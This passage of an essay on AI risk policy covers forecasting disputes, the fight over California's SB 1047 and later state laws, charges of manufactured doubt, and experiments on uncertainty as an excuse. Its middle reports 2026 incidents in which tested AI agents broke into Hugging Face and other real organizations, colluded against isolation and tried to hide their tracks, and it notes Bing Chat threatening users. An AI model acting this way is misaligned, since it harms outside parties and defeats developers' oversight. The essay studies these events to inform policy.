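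So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger against measures with serious drawbacks than against measures with minor ones, and that is roughly how they use it. The calculation also depends heavily on e, which the tournament did not estimate. If they are right that restrictions increase the risk, e is negative, and restrictions are a mistake however high p is. Their opponents could accept everything they say about forecasting and still disagree about whether restrictions increase the risk.

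Another problem is that a forecast of extinction already includes a guess about how people will respond. If everyone were sure that engineers would deflect a dangerous asteroid, the forecast of death by asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to dismiss the engineers. We can at least estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody does anything, but it is hard even to say what doing nothing about AI would mean, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A government needs an estimate of how much a particular measure would change the risk, which a single overall probability doesn't provide.

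### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, a broader account of their view. They described what they considered the median outcome and again did not attempt probabilities, but they made predictions that could be used to test whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They urged governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy and to rely on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main defense against catastrophe. They also argued that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

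Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that by "normal" they don't mean mundane or predictable. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview in Persuasion, Narayanan compares AI with electricity and says it is valid to worry about existential threats. He expects AI's effects to take decades because many obstacles stand between a new capability and its use throughout the economy.

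*AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035. It objects that this is the wrong question, since AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Slow adoption is also less reassuring about misuse than about jobs, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026).

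That essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers are unusual because even its developers can't foresee them. It argues that a measure needs stronger justification the more it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, burdens those who don't cause the harm directly, and bypasses normal lawmaking. It also explains how restrictions could backfire. Keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands depends on a single chokepoint, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. If training became much cheaper, the restriction would fail, and a society that had relied on it would be unprepared. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead help hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws. They would also tighten screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar materials, which would help against biological attacks whether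 or not AI was involved.

This is a good argument for investing in resilience, but a weaker one against restrictions, since a government can do both. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run. In their historical example, teenagers could bring down major websites when the internet was young, and defenders improved by learning from the damage, but people can learn this way only if they survive the early failures. To prevent extinction, resilience has to stop the chain of events before that point, and Thompson worries that nobody knows all the possible chains.

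### What changed in 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, described what they had got wrong. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how unevenly AI's abilities develop, and so underestimated how fast it could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They now think urgent action against AI-assisted hacking is warranted, want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and support more investment in methods of controlling agents.

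All three errors understated the danger, and they were the kind of error that the 2024 footnote had excluded. The incidents also weaken the 2024 claim that little evidence could change anyone's mind about AI risk, since they changed the minds of two prominent skeptics about part of it. But they did not supply a reference class for extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor still list the 2024 essay as foundational in *At a glance*, a guide to their most important essays.

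Other skeptics also object only to the numbers and take the risks seriously. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues for examining each route to catastrophe separately. It cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that tried to rule out ways AI could cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but could not rule out an AI secretly producing very powerful greenhouse gases. This method can test each scenario against physical limits without estimating an overall probability. But as Breakthrough Journal notes, a war that killed hundreds of millions would pass RAND's test, so extinction is too narrow a standard for safety.

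According to the same article, it is reassuring that the highly publicized incidents involved models that companies were testing under extreme conditions, without the safeguards of their commercial products. Kapoor and Narayanan drew nearly the opposite lesson, that testing is itself a source of danger. Their reading seems better, because Hugging Face was a real company that had not agreed to be part of the test.

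Some commentators think the argument is over. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, tells readers of *The Nation* to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". "Denier" would poorly describe Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that AI is dangerous in specific ways but dispute how much those dangers imply about extinction.

They say that the incidents also support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' misbehavior became public while they were still far from able to do serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. If that pattern continues, people will get warnings in time to act on them. In terms of the climate example, this is a claim about q, the chance that the evidence arrives before the harm does, and a high q makes waiting reasonable. But investigators can only learn from the agents they catch, and those are more likely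 to be the ones that hide badly. The incidents are therefore some evidence that q is high, but weaker evidence than if investigators could also detect agents that hide well.

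## AI: calls for more evidence before legislation

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to prevent AI disasters of a kind that had never occurred. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test whether such a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down the electric grid, and to take reasonable steps against any danger they found. They would also have needed a way to shut down any model still in their possession. Several of the bill's most influential opponents said that legislators did not yet have the evidence to act, though they did not claim that such disasters were impossible.

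### The dispute over SB 1047

On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, urged the legislature to put the bill aside for further study. She wrote in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She saw little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which she thought the bill neglected. She also objected that the bill tied a company's liability to official guidance that did not exist yet, and that developers had no standardized tests to determine with confidence whether a model could cause "critical harm".

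Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied four days later that the bill was about dangers OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified, rather than about extinction. It called for tests that the largest developers had already promised governments they would run. The legislature was handling discrimination and deepfakes in separate bills. He wrote that if lawmakers waited for standards to become completely clear, they would "never enact any legislation at all".

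This overstates what Lofgren wanted, since usable tests might exist within a few years even if perfect ones never do. But she did not say how good the tests would have to be, and the bill would have given companies a strong reason to develop them. Her objection about liability was better, because it is hard to defend punishing a company under an unfinished standard. She did support the bill's protection for whistleblowers and its plan for public computing research.

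In *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), NetChoice and other industry groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a general-purpose AI model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that ideally nobody will ever have such evidence. It was more useful in 2024 to ask whether tests showed models getting better at the steps that lead to a weapon, though experts disagreed about how worrying the results were. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) described SB 1047 as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

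Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for something harmless. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing.

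In a statement from the California State Senate, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms can be right, since a cost threshold can miss a dangerous small model and burden a harmless large one. The more serious weakness of the veto message is that Newsom did not specify what result of the analysis would justify a law. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he did recruit the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts to do the analysis, and that he promised to work with the legislature again in its next session.

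### The demand to know the marginal risk

In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (December 2024), Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued that governments should go beyond existing law only once they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. He pointed out that decades of policy already apply to computer systems, so a government that passes no new law does not leave AI unregulated. He also cited past false alarms, such as claims that OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Much more powerful models, he argued, had since been in use for years with little effect on security.

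The GPT-2 example is good evidence that people can misjudge a particular model, and a reason to discount those who made the mistake. It is much weaker evidence about later models, because the worry is that models will become dangerous as their abilities grow. Shortly before the first harmful model, the record would also show only harmless ones.

Casado credited his approach to a group of leading academics, but he defined marginal risk more narrowly than they did. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the additional risk from AI compared with existing technologies such as search engines. Casado defines it as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. Suppose that the annual chance of a deliberately caused epidemic is 0.1% without AI and 0.3% with it, and that an epidemic would cost $5 trillion. Under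 the academics' definition, the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points, with an expected cost of $10 billion a year, but under Casado's it might be zero, because bioterrorism is not a new class of risk.

The academics were more cautious about legislation than about collecting information. They wrote that if policy makers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", but they defined neither phrase. They also recommended more transparency from developers, suggested a registry of capable models, and wanted an early warning system as soon as possible, with reports on how people misuse AI. They expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future. Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, has argued against relying on extinction probabilities, and his argument allows for the same kinds of measures. Casado borrowed the academics' demand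 for evidence but did not mention the measures that would produce it.

In July 2025 all seventeen, with three new co-authors, published a revised position. Citing tobacco and fossil fuels, they now warned that people had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and wrote that policy makers should not stay idle while the evidence is weak. They wanted governments to require major AI companies to disclose their safety practices to the public as well as to officials, and to protect independent researchers who test models in good faith. Companies' terms of service can expose such researchers to account bans or legal action. The group still recommended a focus on marginal risk, but nobody could now fairly cite it to support waiting and doing nothing.

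### Who produces the evidence

Some months before that revision, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell criticized the 2024 proposal and others like it in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that the existing evidence about AI is biased toward understating its risks, so a government that acts only on what researchers have shown will systematically neglect some dangers.

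One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, for example, but the model may still express subtler prejudices that few tests detect. And there is no record of harm from dangers without precedent. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after nine successful launches. If each launch had carried a 10% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine successes in a row, so the successes were weak evidence of safety.

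The other reason is financial ties to industry. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a handful of prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen academics behind the 2024 proposal had ties to companies, including Meta and Databricks, that the document did not disclose. A note added the next month disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The 2025 version listed such ties.

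These ties should have been public from the start, but they don't show that money changed anyone's opinion. The 88% figure includes even a professor who received one grant many years ago. More importantly, bias in the evidence doesn't show how large the risk is. If companies hide bad results, the danger is probably greater than the published record suggests, but nobody can say by how much without seeing the missing results. The argument is therefore a better reason to look for evidence than to impose a ban.

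### Rules on conduct and rules on reporting

Casper and colleagues reach much the same conclusion by dividing regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much as food regulations ban certain ingredients. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, mainly by making them document and report it, much as food regulations require nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They see it as a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules are meant to produce the missing information.

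They list fifteen goals, including registering advanced models, reporting risk assessments and serious incidents, letting outsiders examine systems, and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government AI safety institute. The distinction also answers part of Newsom's objection to cost thresholds, because a badly chosen threshold can do real damage when it decides who may release a model but mainly creates unnecessary paperwork when it decides who must register.

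This is the reasoning behind the monitoring option in the climate example, and it has the same limits. Reports are of little use if the government has nobody qualified to read them or would not act on their findings.

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that fifteen requirements would burden developers. They argue that paperwork is much less burdensome than restrictions, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised the most demanding steps, such as risk assessments. But if those companies keep their promises, the government will learn less about them from the law than one would expect from the list of requirements. Most of the new information would have to come from companies that promised nothing, which would face a heavier burden, or from companies that would otherwise have broken their promises.

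The second objection is that reporting rules will lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues reply that if restrictions follow, it will be because the information persuaded policy makers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from knowledge. This reply is more convincing as an answer to a company that fears what people might learn than to someone who fears that officials will misread the reports. A new reporting law will increase the number of recorded incidents even if nothing has become more dangerous, and in 1976 thirteen sick men at one army camp led to a nationwide vaccination program.

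They don't discuss whether rules that produce evidence can be kept separate from rules that govern conduct. One of their goals is to let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. A developer that did less than the others could then lose a lawsuit, so the reporting rule would in effect set a standard of conduct. SB 1047 also combined the two kinds of rule. Its testing requirement would have produced evidence, and its duty to take reasonable steps against danger would have governed how companies responded to that evidence.

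Companies also have an incentive not to document dangers, as Casper and colleagues describe. Lawyers advise against putting them in writing because an engineer's worried email can lose a case in court. A law that only required companies to report what they find would add to this incentive, since they could most easily avoid reporting dangers by not looking for them. A duty to report therefore needs a duty to test, which is the part of SB 1047 that Lofgren thought premature.

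### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written by 96 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Governments that act before they have good evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society exposed to a danger that arrives first.

The dilemma applies more to some dangers than to others. The report finds that AI already causes some harms, such as scams and privacy violations, and a government can regulate those on ordinary evidence. For other dangers, including AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of human control, the evidence is partial and experts' predictions differ widely.

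A partial solution is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a blueprint that matches possible discoveries to policies, and Transformer noted that this resembled the "if-then commitments" that some AI companies had begun to adopt. For example, if a model can replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer must keep it secure enough that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still accept the rule, because it requires little of developers until somebody builds one. Transformer also thought that such a blueprint would show who was sincere, since anyone who wants policy to follow evidence should be able to say which evidence would be enough.

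The rule works only if the test for the dangerous ability is reliable and somebody runs it in time. Passing a law can take two years, so legislators who start writing only after the warning may be too late, even if the warning is clear. Transformer therefore favored a law that requires companies to write and follow such commitments but lets them decide the content, at least until researchers know more about which abilities to look for.

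### What states enacted, and what Congress did not

California adopted something close to this. Newsom's experts delivered their report in June 2025, and on 29 September, a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and general duty to take reasonable steps against catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on safety plans and incident reports.

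Both are mainly measures for gathering evidence. Their main weakness is that most of the evidence comes from the companies, and SB 53 does not require them to hire an outside auditor. Still, California's request for more evidence delayed legislation for a year, after which a law passed. Nobody can know whether the delay did harm, because that depends on what the earlier bill would have prevented in that time.

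Elsewhere, opponents resisted even reporting requirements. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again.

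Much of the industry's case against state laws has nothing to do with scientific uncertainty. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, that fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for small businesses. That is a reasonable argument for one national law, but a poor one for blocking state laws before a national law exists. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. In June 2026 a bipartisan draft from two House members proposed a three-year freeze, and a safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

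The same two members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill would have barred states from adding requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues consider these measures the most urgent when knowledge is poor. In November Trahan announced a change that would let stricter state laws stand.

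### From theory to incidents

By then the dangers were less theoretical. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents took part in the July 2026 test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was supposed to keep them isolated from one another, but about 700 joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests.

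NetChoice's 2024 claim remains literally true, because it was about people using AI to cause mass casualties, and nobody died in these incidents. But opponents of regulation could no longer say that only theorists worried about AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. The Hugging Face case also shows that companies can report only what they notice, which limits reporting laws. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Governments therefore need to know how well developers monitor their agents, as well as what the agents have done.

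Some developers began asking for a slower pace themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. President Trump did not want binding rules, and on 29 September he and six technology companies signed a White House accord instead. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and more board oversight. The audits could produce useful evidence, but the accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

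A Bloomberg editorial the following month, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, shows how the appeal to uncertainty had changed since 2024. It argues that extinction scenarios are "far from an expert consensus", citing the *International AI Safety Report* and two other surveys of the field, and attributes the recent incidents to engineering and oversight flaws that known security practices can fix. But it also calls on Congress to require companies to disclose dangerous abilities and safety incidents to the government in confidence, to clarify who is liable for harm, and to pay for more testing.

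That combination is much easier to defend than NetChoice's position, but the reasoning about risk is weaker than the recommendations. Experts may not agree that a disaster is likely, but that doesn't mean they agree it is unlikely, and the *International AI Safety Report* treats their disagreement as part of the problem governments face. It is reassuring that familiar practices could have prevented the incidents, but leading companies had not followed them. The editorial also prefers confidential reports, which would make companies less afraid of revealing security weaknesses or trade secrets but would prevent independent researchers from checking the findings.

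### Congress after the November election

In mid-September 2026, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially run out of time to act on AI before the midterm elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and Trump still opposed regulation. The Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

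These numbers are too small to pass a law over the president's veto. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favor, it would need at least 11 Republican senators and, on the current count, 31 Republican representatives. Trump said after the election that he did not want to spend two years "vetoing everything", but he also threatened to veto the Democrats' agenda, according to AP's *Democratic sweep of Congress ushers in a new era*.

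The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who wants much stronger regulation, thinks that compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers might win enough votes in both parties, while rules to slow AI development would not. If he is right, the measures that could pass are the same ones that Casper and colleagues' argument supports. Congress can also gather evidence without the president's signature. Wiblin suggests asking company employees under oath what evidence they have that using AI to improve AI is safe, and whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish.

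He doubts that Congress will go much further until another incident shocks people at least as much as the one at Hugging Face. He may be right about the politics, but waiting for a shock before regulating leaves the evidence dilemma unresolved and relies on the next failure being alarming enough to get attention without being catastrophic.

### Is anyone manufacturing doubt about AI?

Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, was early to ask whether skepticism about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could be used to avoid regulation. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), he described this skepticism as still mostly honest intellectual debate. But he saw great potential for companies to exploit it, since they might have a strong profit motive to play down the danger. He also expected them to succeed, because the subject is inherently uncertain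 and there are many skeptics to cite. A company could do this without inventing doubts, by helping sincere skeptics reach a larger audience, as tobacco companies did with genuine studies.

Interested parties have spread doubt about AI risk in order to stop laws, which meets the definition of manufactured doubt. NetChoice did so in its letter to Newsom. According to Fortune (2024), Casado told an audience that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and should not drive the conversation about AI policy, but that on SB 1047 he "was actually driving the conversation". His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had also lobbied against the bill directly, and a16z (2024) said in a letter to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead. Both sides now spend money on elections too. Andreessen Horowitz has backed a political group that opposes strict state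 AI laws, and Anthropic has funded one that favors safety rules.

All of this was fairly open. Newsom knew who NetChoice was and could discount its claims, whereas many doctors who read the tobacco industry's pamphlet in 1954 saw the name of a respected geneticist. The undisclosed affiliations in the 2024 proposal are more like the tobacco case. But the proposal supported transparency, and its authors later asked for compulsory disclosure, which would be unexpected from people hired to cause delay.

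One piece of evidence suggests that uncertainty was not the real objection for some companies. Wiener wrote in 2024 that several technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the bills on deepfakes, discrimination and similar harms, for which there was plenty of evidence. He was not neutral, and a company can have good reasons to oppose a badly written bill against a real harm. But a company that objects to rules on both proven and unproven dangers is unlikely to change its mind because of better evidence.

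Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess which of three quotations come from the tobacco and climate debates and which from a letter opposing SB 1047, and it is hard to tell. The resemblance is limited evidence of bad faith, since a person who honestly thinks the evidence is weak will say much the same as one who is paid to. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who said that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". That is not always true, since Russell Alexander asked for more evidence about swine flu while urging the government to make the vaccine.

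No one has yet produced records showing that managers at AI companies privately accept risks they deny in public, like the records that incriminated the tobacco companies. Several AI developers have made few public denials that such records could contradict. Anthropic has stated in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Korea Times.

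Critics therefore often make the opposite charge, that AI companies exaggerate the danger. Hiscott describes a cynical interpretation in which industry leaders present themselves as the only people able to solve the problem, so that regulators turn to them for guidance and they gain control over their own oversight. Casado also worries about regulatory capture. Warnings that AI is enormously powerful may impress investors as well. The charge does not fit every company. Google thanked Newsom for the veto, which a company trying to frighten regulators would be unlikely to do. The charge is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to withhold its latest model over safety concerns, since delaying a product costs money. A warning in a regulatory filing is weaker evidence of sincerity, because it helps protect a company from lawsuits by its investors.

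The two charges could be true of different companies, or of the same company in different years. Neither establishes how dangerous AI is. It took lawsuits to open the tobacco industry's files, and the new committee chairs in Congress will have the power to demand similar records from AI developers.

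## Experiments on uncertainty as an excuse

In laboratory experiments, researchers can offer people the same uncertain prospect with and without a personal reason to think badly of it, and compare their choices. This is close to rerunning the debate over SB 1047 without the uncertainty to see who would still have opposed the bill, which nobody can do. The sums are small, but participants come up with any excuses themselves, since no public relations firm is trying to influence them.

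### Risk to a charity and risk to oneself

Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, tested whether people use risk as a reason not to give. One hundred Stanford undergraduates chose between money for themselves and money for the American Red Cross. Each received $20 for taking part, and Exley carried out one of their choices, picked at random.

The first step was to find out how much each student cared about the Red Cross. The median student was indifferent between receiving $10 and having the Red Cross receive $16. The students then put a value on lotteries, such as a 95% chance that the Red Cross would get $16 and a 5% chance that it would get nothing. In some choices the alternative was a certain sum for the Red Cross, and in others it was a certain sum for the student. Exley did the same with lotteries that paid the student $10. On average, risk lowered the value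 of the lotteries by these amounts:

| | Lottery and alternative benefit the same party | One benefits the student, the other the Red Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross lottery, 5% risk of nothing | 8% | 32% |
| Red Cross lottery, 50% risk of nothing | About 50% | 60% |
| Student's own lottery, 50% risk of nothing | About 50% | 40% |

For the median student, an 8% drop means the first lottery was worth as much as a certain $14.72 for the Red Cross, or $9.20 in cash at that student's own exchange rate. But when the alternative was cash, the student valued the lottery at only $6.80.

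Ordinary dislike of risk can't explain the difference, because a student who dislikes risk should discount the lottery equally in both columns. Ordinary selfishness can't explain it either, since the exchange rate of $10 to $16 already allows for it. The columns differ in whether the student gains by valuing the lottery less. Distrust of the Red Cross or the experimenter would not explain why students tolerated more risk in their own lotteries when the alternative was a donation.

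The argument depends heavily on the exchange rate, which Exley estimated from a single list of choices at the start. At both levels of risk, the Red Cross lottery was worth 20 to 26% less when the student's own money was at stake. If the first list slightly overstated a student's generosity, and the true rate was $10 to about $20, the student would produce much the same pattern without making any excuses. Exley rounded each rate up to the next $2, which works against this error but may not remove it.

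A second task makes excuses the more likely explanation. It repeats a 2007 experiment by Dana and colleagues, in which participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. Chance determined whether the other person would get $1 if they took the $6 and $5 if they took the $5, or the reverse. When Dana's participants knew that taking $6 would leave the other person with $1, 26% took it. When they weren't told but could find out for free, half chose not to. Among those whose $6 would in fact leave the other person with $1, 63% took it. In Exley's version, about a fifth of the students gave up the extra dollar when they knew the consequences but took it when they could avoid knowing. These students also marked down risky donations the most.

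Exley's main figures leave out 42 students who would not give up $10 even to send the Red Cross $30, and one whose answers were inconsistent. The results therefore describe people who care at least somewhat about the charity, which makes sense because someone who doesn't care doesn't need an excuse. Of the 57 who remained, 65% shifted in the direction that favored themselves, some by less than one percentage point. A smaller study of 44 students found an effect at least as large when the money went to another participant instead of a charity.

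### Odds that nobody knows

Exley's students knew the exact odds, whereas people who appeal to uncertainty usually say that nobody knows them. Economists who run such experiments call unknown odds "ambiguity", which is much the same as Knight's "uncertainty". Most people would rather bet on known odds than on unknown ones.

Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, found that the preference for known odds over ambiguous ones can reverse when ambiguity is convenient. Participants chose between a fairly equal division of money and an unfair one, which gave the other person less and made that person's payment depend on a lottery. More people chose the unfair division when the lottery's odds were ambiguous than when they were known to be 50%. Fewer would have done so if they had disliked ambiguity on the other person's behalf.

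*Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (Haisley and Weber, 2005), an earlier paper from the same project, reports that people kept their rosy view of the ambiguous lottery even when they could earn money by judging it accurately. This suggests they partly believed it. But the bias disappeared when people had to stand by a view of ambiguity they had formed before they had a reason to favor it. Russell Alexander's proposal on swine flu vaccine had a similar advantage, because officials would have agreed on what the evidence meant before they knew which decision it would support.

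Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, used Exley's method to compare known odds, odds within a stated range and completely unknown odds. People gave less when the odds were ambiguous than when they were known. After separating excuses from ordinary dislike of ambiguity, however, Garcia and colleagues found that people used all three kinds of uncertainty as an excuse, and did so no more when the odds were unknown than when they were known.

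Garcia and colleagues reasonably object that Haisley and Weber asked people to estimate the other person's prospects only after they had chosen, so the estimates may show how people justify a past decision rather than how they made it. Garcia and colleagues also suggest that people may have given less because ambiguity made a gift seem less valuable. This explanation seems to fit Haisley and Weber's game poorly, because the ambiguity there came with the unfair option, not the generous one.

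Replications of Exley's result have found that people make excuses, but they differ on which ones. Garcia and colleagues found clear evidence that people play down risks to their own money when the alternative is a donation, but only some evidence that they exaggerate risks to the charity. Another replication found only the exaggeration, and its effects were smaller than Exley's. In *Upset but (almost) correct*, Verrina (2025) repeated the structure of a related, well-known 2015 experiment on self-serving beliefs with a larger sample and did not find the effect. If anything, people's beliefs leaned the other way. So people seem to use uncertainty as an excuse for keeping money, but the effect is probably smaller and less dependable than the first studies suggested.

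### Uncertainty that makes people more considerate

In *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behaviour*, Kappes, Nussberger and colleagues (2018) found that people act less prosocially when they are unsure whether their choice will harm someone (outcome uncertainty), but more prosocially when they are unsure how badly that person would be affected (impact uncertainty). Someone with the flu who is deciding whether to go to work faces both kinds, because they don't know whether anyone will catch it or whether a colleague who does would feel ill for a day or end up in the hospital.

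In the first study by Kappes and colleagues, 833 online workers could take 100 cents and leave a stranger 10, or take 85 cents and leave the stranger 85. To create outcome uncertainty, the researchers hid the stranger's payment, as in the experiment by Dana and colleagues, and let participants reveal it for free. People behaved more selfishly when the payment was hidden, as in earlier studies. Some of them may have seemed selfish only because they were in a hurry, since participants had to take the extra step of looking to count as considerate.

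To create impact uncertainty, the researchers told participants the stranger might be rich, poor or somewhere in between. If people used this doubt as an excuse, they should have treated the stranger as rich. Instead, they were about as generous as people who knew the stranger was poor, and more generous than people told nothing about the stranger's income. This last difference was modest, at most about 12 percentage points. It did not appear when the uncertainty was about whether the stranger was an extrovert, which has nothing to do with how much the money would help.

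In a hypothetical version, 903 participants imagined that they had a contagious disease and an important project to finish at the office. Some read that they might infect either a young colleague, who would barely suffer, or an old one, who would suffer severely. They were more willing to stay home than those who read nothing about their colleagues, and about as willing as those who read that they would most likely infect someone vulnerable.

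In the break-even formula, outcome uncertainty is about p, the probability of the harm, and impact uncertainty is about D, its size. The expected loss depends only on their product, so the formula gives no reason to treat the two uncertainties differently. Kappes and colleagues suggest that people do so because doubt about whether any harm will follow lets them feel less responsible, while doubt about how much someone would suffer makes them think about that person and guard against the worst case.

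This could help to explain why the tobacco companies questioned whether smoking caused cancer, and why the memory of 1918 so strongly affected officials in 1976. But the finding has limits that matter for catastrophic risk. When the chance that the stranger was poor fell from 50% to 10%, people were not significantly more generous than those in the comparison group, and most catastrophes that people argue about are less likely than 10%. The effect also depended on emphasis. Participants who read that the stranger was equally likely to be rich, middle-income or poor behaved no better than those who read nothing, unless the instructions repeated the point.

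### Paying together to prevent a loss

In each of these experiments, one person made the decision. Preventing a catastrophe usually requires many people or countries to act, and uncertainty can then cause failure even if no one uses it as an excuse.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips to a common project. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to every player, but if the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost about €15. Players first made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of their own contributions, and then decided how much to contribute. The instructions did not mention the climate.

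In some games the players knew the threshold. In others, they knew only that a computerized wheel would pick it afterwards, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely. The size of the loss could also be fixed or left to the wheel. The results for ten groups in each version were:

| Threshold | Loss for each player | Groups that avoided the loss | Average total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
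| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
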